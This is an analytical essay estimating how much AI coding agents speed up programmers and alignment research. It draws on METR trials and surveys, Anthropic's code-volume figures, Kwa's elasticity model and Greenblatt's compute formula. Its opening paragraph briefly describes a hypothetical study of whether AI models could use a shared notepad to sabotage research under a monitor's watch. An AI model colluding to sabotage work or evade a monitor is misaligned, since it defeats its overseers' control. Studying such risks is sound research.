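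At METR, Kwa (2026) ran an exercise in which three researchers planned their work as if they had far more capable agents, able to complete about half of well-defined tasks that take a person 200 hours. Afterwards he sketched how a future project might go if it studied whether several AI models could use a shared notepad to sabotage research while a monitor watched them. In the sketch, the project takes 42 days, but the agents work for only about 8 hours of that, not counting the time to run the tests.

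In Kwa's schedule, sign-off and review take 24 days, including 14 in which an AI company examines the findings before publication. Another 10 days pass while the team waits for access to an unreleased model, trains other models and has contractors check some of the results. The researcher spends about 6 days on planning, reading and writing, and the final tests take 2 days. Agents that worked ten times faster would shorten this six-week schedule by about seven hours.

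This is one person's guess about one project, and an outside organisation like METR has to wait for access that a company's own staff may already have. But those staff would still have to wait for experiments. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies considered what would happen if 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster, replaced each employee. The interviews pointed to computing power for experiments as a likely bottleneck even with 900 times as much thinking.

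Researchers can work on other projects while they wait. A researcher who runs four projects at once may finish nearly four times as many in a year, although each takes as long as before. This helps less when a company needs one particular answer before it releases its next model. Kwa also expects the overhead of switching between projects to eventually become too great, and the projects may need the same computers.

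Agents could shorten some of the waits. Kwa suggests that researchers might start long experiments before they know whether they will need the results. His colleague Tom Cunningham would have agents predict a reviewer's comments so that he could improve a draft before sending it out. Starting experiments early uses extra computing power, so it is less useful where chips are already scarce. Predicting comments would reduce the number of review rounds but would not shorten the final review.

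### A hundred-hour project

The hours in this table are invented. They show how the maximum speedup depends on which stages AI takes over.

| Stage | Hours | Would free code and experiments remove the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 10 | No |
| Designing the test | 15 | No, though trial runs would help |
| Writing and debugging code | 35 | Mostly |
| Running experiments | 15 | Yes |
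| Reading results | 15 | No, though much of it is routine |
| Deciding what they show | 10 | Partly |

If AI cut the time for coding and running to zero, 50 hours would remain and the project would go twice as fast. If AI also read the results, 35 hours would remain, for a speedup of about 2.9. If it designed the test too, 20 hours would remain, for a speedup of 5.

Removing the first 50 hours only doubles the speed, while removing the 15 hours of design at the end raises the speedup from 2.9 to 5. As the project gets shorter, each remaining hour matters more, including hours spent waiting. If the 15 hours of running were computing time that AI couldn't shorten, removing the coding alone would give a speedup of about 1.5. An AI that also read the results and designed the test would raise the speedup to only 2.9.

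Leike thinks that judgement takes a small fraction of the time. In the example project, framing and deciding take 20 hours, and design adds another 15. There seems to be no published breakdown of how alignment researchers spend their time that would show whether the example is realistic. In early 2026 METR asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, how they divided their working hours, but did not publish the answers with the rest of the survey. In one of his models of researcher uplift at Anthropic, Kwa assumed that, before AI, researchers spent 50% of their time coding.

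An published a breakdown of the hours spent on the exam-question project. The project took one researcher about 80 hours over ten days, with AI agents doing much of the work. Framing took 8 hours, collecting and formatting data 10, building and operating the software 42, designing the evaluation and analysing the results 12, and checking and interpretation 8. If the data and software work took no time, 28 hours would remain, and the project would go about 2.9 times faster.

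These hours come from a project that AI had already made much shorter. It would have taken a doctoral student about six months by hand, according to a guess An made afterwards. Even with agents writing the programs, more than half of the researcher's time went into building, testing and fixing the software. Accidental work can therefore remain the largest part of a project even after AI has removed much of that work. But this was a single project outside alignment, and An was also studying how to work with the agents.

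Owen's 2024 interviews with eight AI researchers also suggested that planning and forming hypotheses took relatively little time, while coding and debugging took a lot. One researcher said that a model able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time, which would allow a speedup of up to 2.5 times. Another expected the same model to save only hours or days in a project of several months. Owen found it hard to say how long planning took, because it overlapped with designing experiments and reading other people's work.

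Surveys of programmers are larger but no easier to use, because much of the difference between their estimates comes from what the researchers counted as coding. According to *Time Warp* (2025), developers at Microsoft spent about 11% of their week coding, 9% debugging, 6% designing new systems and 12% in meetings and other communication. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites surveys that put active coding at 11–16% of the week, and another source that puts it above 60% by including work such as debugging and refactoring (reorganising existing code). Making coding instantaneous would speed up the whole job by 1.12 times if coding takes 11% of the week, and by 2.5 times if it takes 60%.

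### When AI does the thinking

*The Specification Paradox* argues that AI can't remove essential complexity, and also that understanding the problem, setting requirements and checking the result remain "largely dependent on human expertise". The thought experiment about the imaginary machine supports only the first claim, because an AI system may be able to handle a difficulty that remains even when code and experiments take no effort.

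Brooks could treat the two claims as one because in 1986 only people did conceptual work. He considered a broader kind of AI, which Parnas had defined as using computers for problems that previously required human intelligence, but agreed with Parnas that it had no general technology behind it. Methods for recognising speech, for example, seemed to have little in common with methods for recognising images. Today the same language model can write code, suggest a hypothesis and read transcripts, so this reason for setting AI aside no longer applies.

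AI systems already do some of the work that the imaginary machine would leave. When Wen and colleagues stopped giving their agents a fixed sequence of steps, the agents began to design quick, cheap experiments to test an assumption before committing to a full training run. In An's project, an AI system drafted the 24 criteria for judging the questions. The engineers and researchers Anthropic (2025) surveyed among its staff still kept high-level design and matters of taste for themselves, but many called the boundary a "moving target". Over six months, designing or planning code rose from 1% to 10% of their use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That figure measures how often people asked for such help, not how good it was.

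So essential work is not reserved for humans, and the ceilings in the 100-hour example hold only while people do the remaining stages at their old speed. Brooks's argument still implies that someone or something has to deal with the difficulty. An agent with a confused idea of deception will design a useless test, just as a confused researcher would. How much time the researcher saves depends on how often the agent gets it right and how long she needs to find out whether it did.

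A simple model makes this more exact. Suppose the researcher would need *h* hours to do a task herself, and *c* hours to check an agent's attempt. If the attempt is unusable with probability *q*, and she then does the task herself, her expected time is:

expected time = *c* + *qh*

Designing the test takes her 15 hours. If she can check an agent's design in 3 hours but has to discard one in three and design the test herself, she spends 3 + 15/3 = 8 hours on average. With coding, running and reading no longer taking her time, the 100-hour project takes 28 hours, a speedup of about 3.6. The speedup would be 2.9 if she always designed the test herself and 5 if design took no time.

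Using the agent saves time only if *c* is less than (1 − *q*)*h*, which here is 10 hours. Making the agent faster would not help her, because the model already treats the agent's time as zero. She would save time if the agent got more designs right or explained them clearly enough for her to check them faster. The model also assumes that she recognises every unusable design. On a hard-to-supervise task she may accept a bad one, and the project would then finish sooner but with a wrong answer.

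Some decisions may need people for a different reason. Whether a white lie counts as deception, for example, depends partly on what people want from a model, and an AI system has to learn that from them, however capable it is. Like Brooks's clients, people may not know what they want until they have tried a few versions of the model. An AI agent could produce these versions quickly, but people would still need time to try them and react.

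### Theoretical and empirical research

The imaginary machine removes only accidental work, so it would do little to speed up theoretical alignment research. A theorist might study debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the right answer. She writes little code and seldom waits for a training run. She chooses definitions and assumptions, proves what follows from them, and decides what the proof implies for real systems, and almost all of that is essential complexity.

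But proving a result is also a crisp task, and AI has become very good at it. In March 2026, Africa tentatively expected automation of well-defined theoretical work to lag 6 to 12 months behind automation of experimental machine learning. At the time, the best model had solved 37.5% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. Todd counted hundreds of open problems solved by October, which makes Africa's estimate look too cautious, at least for proofs. These solutions also show that AI can greatly speed up essential work when the result is easy to check.

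Choosing the definitions is harder to automate. Suppose a theorist spends 40 hours on definitions and assumptions, 50 on the proof and 10 on its implications. If AI finds the proof instantly, she works twice as fast. The experimenter in the earlier example gets the same speedup when coding and running experiments take no time. To go faster still, both need help with formalisation and interpretation.

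The experimenter has an advantage here because she can try several definitions and see which give informative results. Africa reports an argument that brute force can partly replace intuition in machine-learning experiments, while in theoretical computer science the step from a real system to an abstract description of it is hard to check. He notes, for example, that Anthropic is keen on running ten experiments on weak models instead of one expensive experiment on a large model.

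A theorist can't tell from her proof whether she has left out something important. She might prove that a jury of AI judges almost always reaches the right verdict, assuming the judges make independent mistakes. Africa reports that work on debate at Google DeepMind went slowly, even with a very strong team and access to automation, partly because of problems that were hard to anticipate, such as juries that were too correlated.

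## How much coding assistants speed up programmers

In the hypothetical 100-hour project, AI that eliminated the time spent coding and running experiments made the researcher twice as fast. A real coding assistant leaves her some of the coding, so her speedup depends on how much faster she can code with it. Many studies have tried to measure this for programmers, and their results vary widely. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature, while a typical study used only five. They concluded that assistants can help, but that the evidence does not yet support a single answer for every setting.

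### The newest measurements

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), the most recent randomised trial, was a pilot that used an AI research task. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, both Anthropic models. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

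The 1.8-fold speedup is the gain from switching from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times faster at this task than they would be alone, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times faster (1.5 × 1.8). But nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so the 1.5 figure is a guess. The task also suits AI well, because anyone can time the script and see whether a change helped. METR counted only the hours people were actively working and left out time spent waiting for an agent.

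Field studies cover far more people, but they mostly count output instead of timing tasks. In early 2026, Microsoft offered its engineers two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of these engineers over about four months and estimated that those who adopted an agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging adds it to the shared code.

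The increase lasted all four months, so the novelty of a new tool does not explain it alone. Microsoft's engineers had already had access to AI for completing code and answering questions for several years, so the 24% comes on top of any gains from those tools. The main weakness is that engineers chose whether to adopt Copilot CLI. Those who were already submitting more code were more likely to try it, and someone who picks up a new tool at the start of a busy month will look more productive even if the tool does nothing.

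Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked at whether extra code leads to more finished software. They used records from 718 companies up to March 2026, and compared companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted late or not at all. After a company adopted coding agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks and projects they completed did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute much of the gap between code written and work completed to code review, which took longer, with reviewers leaving more comments and sending more changes back for revision. Their figures are averages over whole companies, including people who never used the agents, so the effect on users was probably larger.

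Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same narrowing among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, since developers who seemed not to be using AI at the time of adoption may have been using it privately. The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three kinds of tool: code completion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

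| What they counted | Output relative to no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Someone could report a large speedup by counting lines of code or a small one by counting releases. Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck in the later stages, where they still have to review changes and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. If that figure held for research, the standard model described earlier would give a maximum speedup of about 2.5 when AI does half the work instantly, not much above Amdahl's limit of 2. They also found that more new apps were appearing in the main app stores, but people's total use of new apps had not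 grown.

These estimates are observational too. The matching makes it less likely that busy developers explain the result but cannot rule this out, and the data provide little evidence about software quality. Demirer and colleagues also warn that their numbers may not apply to other fields.

METR tried to measure the effect on a whole laboratory in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's performance data, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic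 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this. The estimate also concerns progress in capabilities, which depends on much more than how fast people write code.

### Two trials that compared AI with no AI

The best-known trial dates from early 2025, and its result is now mainly of historical interest. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who contributed to large public software projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it contained 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. The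 246 tasks took two hours on average. When programmers could use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Earlier trials had found that AI helped. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three company trials of code completion, with 4,867 developers, and found a 26% increase in completed tasks, though the estimate was imprecise (95% interval roughly 6% to 46%). Other trials had timed people on artificial exercises, such as writing a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues studied real work instead. They had programmers define each task before the coin flip, so that the result would not be inflated if people split work into smaller pieces when using AI.

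Programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% saving, and experts in machine learning 38%.

The sample of 16 programmers was small, and more than half had never used Cursor before. All of the programmers also knew their projects very well, and the projects had strict standards for new code, so an assistant had little to add and many chances to make mistakes. Becker and colleagues checked 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They did not claim that the result would hold in other settings, and said that better models might well speed up programmers even in this one.

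METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The trial covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time (interval −38% to +9%) and the new ones 4% less (−15% to +9%). Those are task speedups of about 1.2 and 1.04. Both intervals include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference.

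METR thinks these figures are unreliable and probably understate the speedup. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for pay, and some declined to take part. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

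Just a few such tasks can change the measured speedup. Suppose a programmer has two of them, along with six small fixes that take two hours each with or without AI. All eight jobs take 52 hours by hand (6 × 2 + 2 × 20) and 16 hours with AI (6 × 2 + 2 × 2), a speedup of 3.25. If he submits only the six fixes, the trial will show no speedup.

The real bias was probably less extreme, since METR believes only a minority of programmers and tasks were affected. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have put people off. Some participants were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. People who used agents found it hard to report their hours because they often worked on something else while an agent was running. Based on interviews, METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls the trial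 "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

METR's newest design compares programmers' work with two different AI models. People who would refuse to work without AI may be willing to use a slightly older model, so this design avoids most of the refusals. However, it cannot measure the total gain from AI.

### Transcripts and a survey

Another way to avoid the refusals is to let people work normally and estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. An AI model used a summary of each transcript to estimate how many hours an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. METR divided that estimate by the time the staff member had spent. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another.

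METR treats these numbers as a soft upper limit on each person's real gain. They cover only work for which people chose to use AI, and some of that work was not worth much. One staff member looked back at eight pull requests and found that about three and a half were work nobody would have done by hand. Those made up about 47% of the estimated time the person's work would have taken without AI. The AI model's estimates typically differed from people's own by a factor of two or three, and were usually higher. METR also counted a ten-minute block only if the person had typed a message in it, so half an hour spent reading an agent's code might not be counted at all.

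The person with the highest figure usually had more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR's trials timed one task at a time, so they could easily miss a gain from running several at once. Still, the pattern comes from only seven people, and someone who runs several agents may be giving the extra ones less important jobs.

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast. METR also asked three questions about how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The answers to two of these questions should have matched but didn't, which suggests that people found the change in value hard to quantify. Respondents thought their work had already been worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025, when METR's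 first trial found that AI slowed people down. They expected it to be worth 2.5 times as much by March 2027.

The sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people who like AI may have been more likely to answer. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It found published work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more realistic, or they may have given its results too much weight.

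### What Anthropic's staff report

The laboratories' surveys of their own staff are more relevant to alignment research, since some of the respondents do that research. Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, when its best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They recalled figures of 28% and 20% for a year earlier. Anthropic also reported that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code.

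Reported speedups varied a lot around the average. One respondent in seven said they had more than doubled their productivity, while some reported spending more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug or clean up its code. More than half could hand over at most a fifth of their work without closely supervising it. Respondents also said they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it, so the 67% increase in pull requests probably includes a lot of less valuable work.

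Figures from later surveys were higher. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic reported a median self-estimated speedup of twofold and a mean above threefold among the model's heaviest users, according to a post by Hjalmar Wijk that LessWrong forum user wunan shared. Fewer than 20 people answered, and Wijk suspected that their estimates were inflated. Anthropic later polled about 130 employees for the system card, or technical report, on Claude Mythos Preview.

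That poll led to a dispute about a fourfold gain. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an article on Redwood Research's blog, argued that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question would give an answer closer to 1.5. That figure refers to "serial labor acceleration", roughly how much faster employees would have to work without AI to make the same difference to the company. The article said that a true figure of four would radically shorten its author's forecasts for when AI research will be fully automated.

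Despite its staff's enthusiasm, Anthropic concluded in its April *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview that the model did not enable the company to make two years of progress in one, although it was less sure of this than for any earlier model. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

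### The alignment managers' poll

Only one of these figures is specifically about alignment teams, and it comes from an informal poll in Leike's *Alignment is not solved*. Around the release of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

If a manager is exactly indifferent at that price, the answer implies a figure for how much the tools help. Let a team have N people, let AI multiply each person's output by u, and let f be the fraction of the team that the manager would give up. The smaller team with AI then produces as much as the full team without it:

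(1 − f) × N × u = N, so u = 1 / (1 − f)

Giving up 10% of the staff implies that AI makes each person 1.11 times as productive, and giving up 25% implies 1.33 times. These figures apply to the whole job, including meetings and reading. If coding took half of the team's time before AI, as Kwa assumed for Anthropic's researchers, and AI sped up nothing else, AI would have to make coding 1.25 to 2 times as fast to produce these gains.

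This is a rough calculation. Leike does not report how many managers answered or exactly what he asked them. Managers who would give up 25% of their team might have accepted a larger cut if pressed, in which case the tools were worth more to them than the formula suggests. They may also have been reluctant to lose colleagues for reasons unrelated to this year's output. But a manager who could choose whom to lose would probably choose the least productive people. If that quarter of the team produced only 15% of its output, the implied gain would fall from 1.33 to 1.18.

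The poll has one advantage over the staff surveys, because managers had to weigh the tools against something else they valued. METR also recommends asking managers, because their job already involves judging how much their staff produce. (In METR's own survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, but METR considers this weak evidence because most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer.) However, the managers were judging the tools of November 2025. Their researchers now have much better ones, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the poll.

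### Why trials and self-reports disagree

Better models leave much of the disagreement unexplained, since several of these estimates come from the same six months, between August 2025 and January 2026.

| Source | What it measured | Estimated factor |
|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial, new programmers | Time per submitted task | 1.04 |
| METR's second trial, returning programmers | Time per submitted task | 1.2 |
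| Alignment managers' poll | Value of the tools in staff | 1.1–1.3 |
| Anthropic's survey of 132 staff | Own productivity | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's heavy users of Opus 4.5 | Own productivity | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| METR's transcripts | Time on tasks done with AI | 1.5–13 |

Some of the gap comes from programmers misjudging their own speed. In METR's first trial, programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had saved them 20% of their time. They were estimating the time for tasks they had just done, so a change in the kind of work they did cannot explain the error. METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey with a field experiment for the same people and the same measure. It would be a mistake to subtract this error of about 40 percentage points from every later survey, because people may have become better or worse at judging their speed.

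The numbers also measure different things. METR suspects that people asked about productivity often think of how much faster they complete tasks rather than how much more value they produce, and its own respondents reported a threefold gain in speed but at most a twofold gain in value.

The estimates also depend on who takes part. METR's second trial lost some of the programmers who expected the most from AI and some of the tasks on which it would have helped most. Surveys tend to err in the other direction, especially if they concentrate on heavy users. The true average for late 2025 therefore probably lies above the trial's estimates and below the heavy users' own. For a whole job, a speedup factor between 1.1 and 1.5 fits the managers' poll, Anthropic's larger survey, and what Redwood Research's author thought informed employees would say a few months later. The figure for late 2026 should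 be higher, given how much METR's pilot participants gained from a newer model, but no trial has compared working with the newest models to working unaided.

Coding assistants may also help more with research code than with the software in METR's early trials. The programmers in those trials were making careful changes to huge projects that other people depended on. An alignment researcher often writes a short program from scratch, uses it for one experiment and throws it away. One of Anthropic's interviewees handled difficult design problems personally but said that throwaway debugging or research code "goes straight to Claude".

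But someone still has to understand throwaway code for its results to mean anything. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a website with either an AI agent that edited their code directly or an AI chatbot that left them to write the code or adapt its suggestions. The students with the agent produced a more accurate first version, but they understood their code less well and were no more accurate when they had to extend it. They preferred the agent anyway. Students building websites are not researchers, but researchers usually have to change their experiments after seeing the first results. A trial that measures only the time to a first working version leaves out the time they then spend working out what their own code does.

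## How much faster coding speeds up research

To estimate how much research speeds up when coding gets faster, one has to work out how much more valuable a researcher's output becomes, and then how much faster the whole lab advances.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In its May 2026 note on value uplift, METR distinguishes the tasks a person would do on a typical day without AI (old tasks) from those she chooses once she has it (new tasks). For each set, uplift is the time the tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it. Under some simplifying assumptions:

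uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR's example is a software engineer with an eight-hour day. Without AI, a document and a pull request each take her an hour, and she writes four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

The work she used to do in an eight-hour day would take six hours with AI, an uplift of 33%. The work she now does in an eight-hour day would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50%.

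The gain in value is between the two, depending on how well extra pull requests make up for a shortage of documents. If the value of her work is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The gap between the limits widens as AI gets faster. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document still takes an hour, the uplift is 67% on old tasks and 200% on new ones. The same formula then gives a 124% gain in value.

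The upper limit is least informative when people do tasks only because AI has made them quick. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) calls these "Cadillac tasks". One of the two researchers began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one on the first attempt. An app that would have taken him months now takes minutes, so his uplift on new tasks is enormous. But he had built almost no apps before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him. Tasks like these can make the uplift on new tasks exceed the gain in value by any factor.

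People can also shift their effort within one kind of work. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimate that Claude's chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%, because it makes people five times faster at 11% of their work. METR thinks this is probably too high. A translator may be five times faster at the paragraphs she gives the chatbot, but those may be the ones it handles best. Coding tasks vary in the same way, so a large speedup on the code that researchers give to agents may not extend to all the code they used to write.

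If people badly misjudge how much AI helps them, as programmers did in METR's first trial, the uplift could even be smaller on new tasks than on old ones.

### Eight times as much code

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per person per day as in a baseline period, which it gave as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. Code per person had stayed flat until the end of 2024. It reached 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged.

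Anthropic called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Eight is also an average, and a few people running many agents could account for much of it. The average covers everyone who contributed any code in the previous 12 months. It would have risen even without AI if occasional contributors had dropped out, though Kwa doubts this happened.

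Some of the code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Like the personal apps, they were probably worth less than that much of a person's time, though they may still have been very useful.

### From code to researcher uplift

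In July 2026 Kwa calculated what an eightfold rise in code implies for researcher uplift. He began by assuming that the new code was as concise and as useful as the old, and that AI helped with nothing but coding. He used a standard economic formula for the value of work that needs two ingredients:

value = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of her time that a researcher spent coding before she had AI. If AI multiplies her code by M and her other work stays the same, her uplift is:

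U = M^β

With β = 0.5 and M = 8, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. An eightfold rise in her code is three doublings, and each doubling raises the value of her work by 41%.

Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he is quite unsure of it. The result depends heavily on this choice. The same eightfold rise would make researchers 2 times as productive if they had spent a third of their time coding, and 4 times as productive if they had spent two thirds.

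### How well code can replace other work

The formula also assumes that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace other work, is 1. This means that if code takes 10% less time relative to other work, people produce about 10% more code relative to other work. With an elasticity of 0.5 they would produce about 5% more, and with an elasticity of 2 about 20% more.

Kwa compares a low elasticity of substitution to left and right shoes, since a spare left shoe is of little use, and a high one to butter and margarine. Code and thought would be like the shoes if each experiment needed a fixed amount of both. They would be more like butter and margarine if a researcher could run 50 quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

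Nobody knows the elasticity for AI research, so Kwa tried a range of values. For each, he worked out how much faster coding would have to be to produce eight times as much code.

| Elasticity | Coding speedup needed | Share of time then spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | At most 2 |
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
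| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with the elasticity because two effects nearly cancel. At lower elasticities, extra code is less useful, but researchers must be coding faster to produce eight times as much of it. At an elasticity of 0.5, they spend most of their time on other work, so they must be coding about 23 times as fast to produce that much code in the little time that remains. At an elasticity of 2, they spend most of their time coding, so they need to be only about 5 times as fast.

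The match is partly a coincidence, because the estimate is least sensitive to the elasticity when the amount of code has grown about 7.4 times. But the amount of code is still a better starting point than coding speed. If we knew only that researchers coded five times as fast, the same model would give an uplift of 1.7 at an elasticity of 0, 2.2 at 1 and 3 at 2.

An elasticity of 0 is Brooks's case, in which faster coding can at most double the speed of research if coding took half the time. A researcher who can get at most twice as many results can use at most twice as much code. If Anthropic's researchers really produce eight times as much code of the same quality, their work cannot fit this case.

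Kwa concludes that the elasticity is probably at least 0.5. A lower value would require coding to be more than 23 times faster and researchers to spend less than 17% of their time on it, and he finds both hard to believe. At an elasticity of 0.5, the research speedup is still capped, but at 4x instead of 2x. The cap disappears only at an elasticity of 1 or more.

This is the best quantitative evidence that Brooks's limit is too low for AI research, but it depends on the extra code being useful. If people write code because agents have made it easy, whether or not the research needs it, they could produce eight times as much even under Brooks's assumptions, and three quarters of it would be waste.

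### Why the true figure may be lower

AI probably speeds up some kinds of coding much more than others. In a second version of his model, Kwa separated low-stakes code, such as a quick script for plotting data, from high-stakes code, such as the program that runs a large experiment. He assumed that if AI made low-stakes coding 27 times faster, it would make high-stakes coding only 3 times faster. The uplift was then between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much of the coding had been low-stakes.

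AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten programmers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their AI-assisted changes were somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long. Kwa tried a middle value of 1.83, which he calls "sketchy". This reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold, and his second model then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

He doubts that longer code explains much more than that. AI was already writing most of the code when Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the baseline, so the later rise to eight times came mostly from AI producing more code than it had before. In his colleagues' experience, the newer models are not much wordier. But researchers with very fast agents may stop reading the agents' code and so not notice when it becomes bloated.

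Some of the remaining code may be barely useful. Kwa mentions redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. The formula already accounts for diminishing returns to extra code, so low-value code lowers the estimate only if people write more of it than is sensible. They may do so because coding with agents is fun. A commenter on Kwa's post described a similar experience in product development, where people could test more ideas, and faster, but found good ones about as often as before.

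Kwa still thinks researcher uplift at Anthropic is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. He notes that the calculation leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. If AI made people 1.3 times as productive at everything else, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

These are Kwa's own views, and others at METR disagree. His colleague Nate Rush agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from one metric. Rush suggests that AI-written code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave closer to 2.5 times as much useful code. By Kwa's formula, that gives an uplift of only about 1.6. Anthropic has unpublished data that could help settle how much of the code is useful.

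### Computing power

Overall research speedup also depends on computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's article on Anthropic's fourfold productivity claim, uses a formula like Kwa's to combine it with labour:

research speedup = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

Research goes twice as fast if researchers work twice as fast and have twice as much computing power, but the gain is smaller if only the researchers speed up. Kwa's estimated uplift of 2.83 would then speed up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. Doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of about 3.5.

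Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour. With those values, a 2.83-fold uplift would make research 2.07 or 1.37 times as fast. He also doesn't expect the formula to hold when labour or computing power grows more than about thirtyfold, so it offers little guidance about a laboratory with thousands of automated researchers.

In this formula, labour speedup means that everyone works faster. Greenblatt considers this much more valuable than increasing the number of people by the same factor. Four times as many researchers cannot finish a series of experiments in a quarter of the time if each experiment depends on the previous one. Running many agents at once is like hiring more people in this respect, although each agent may also work faster than a person.

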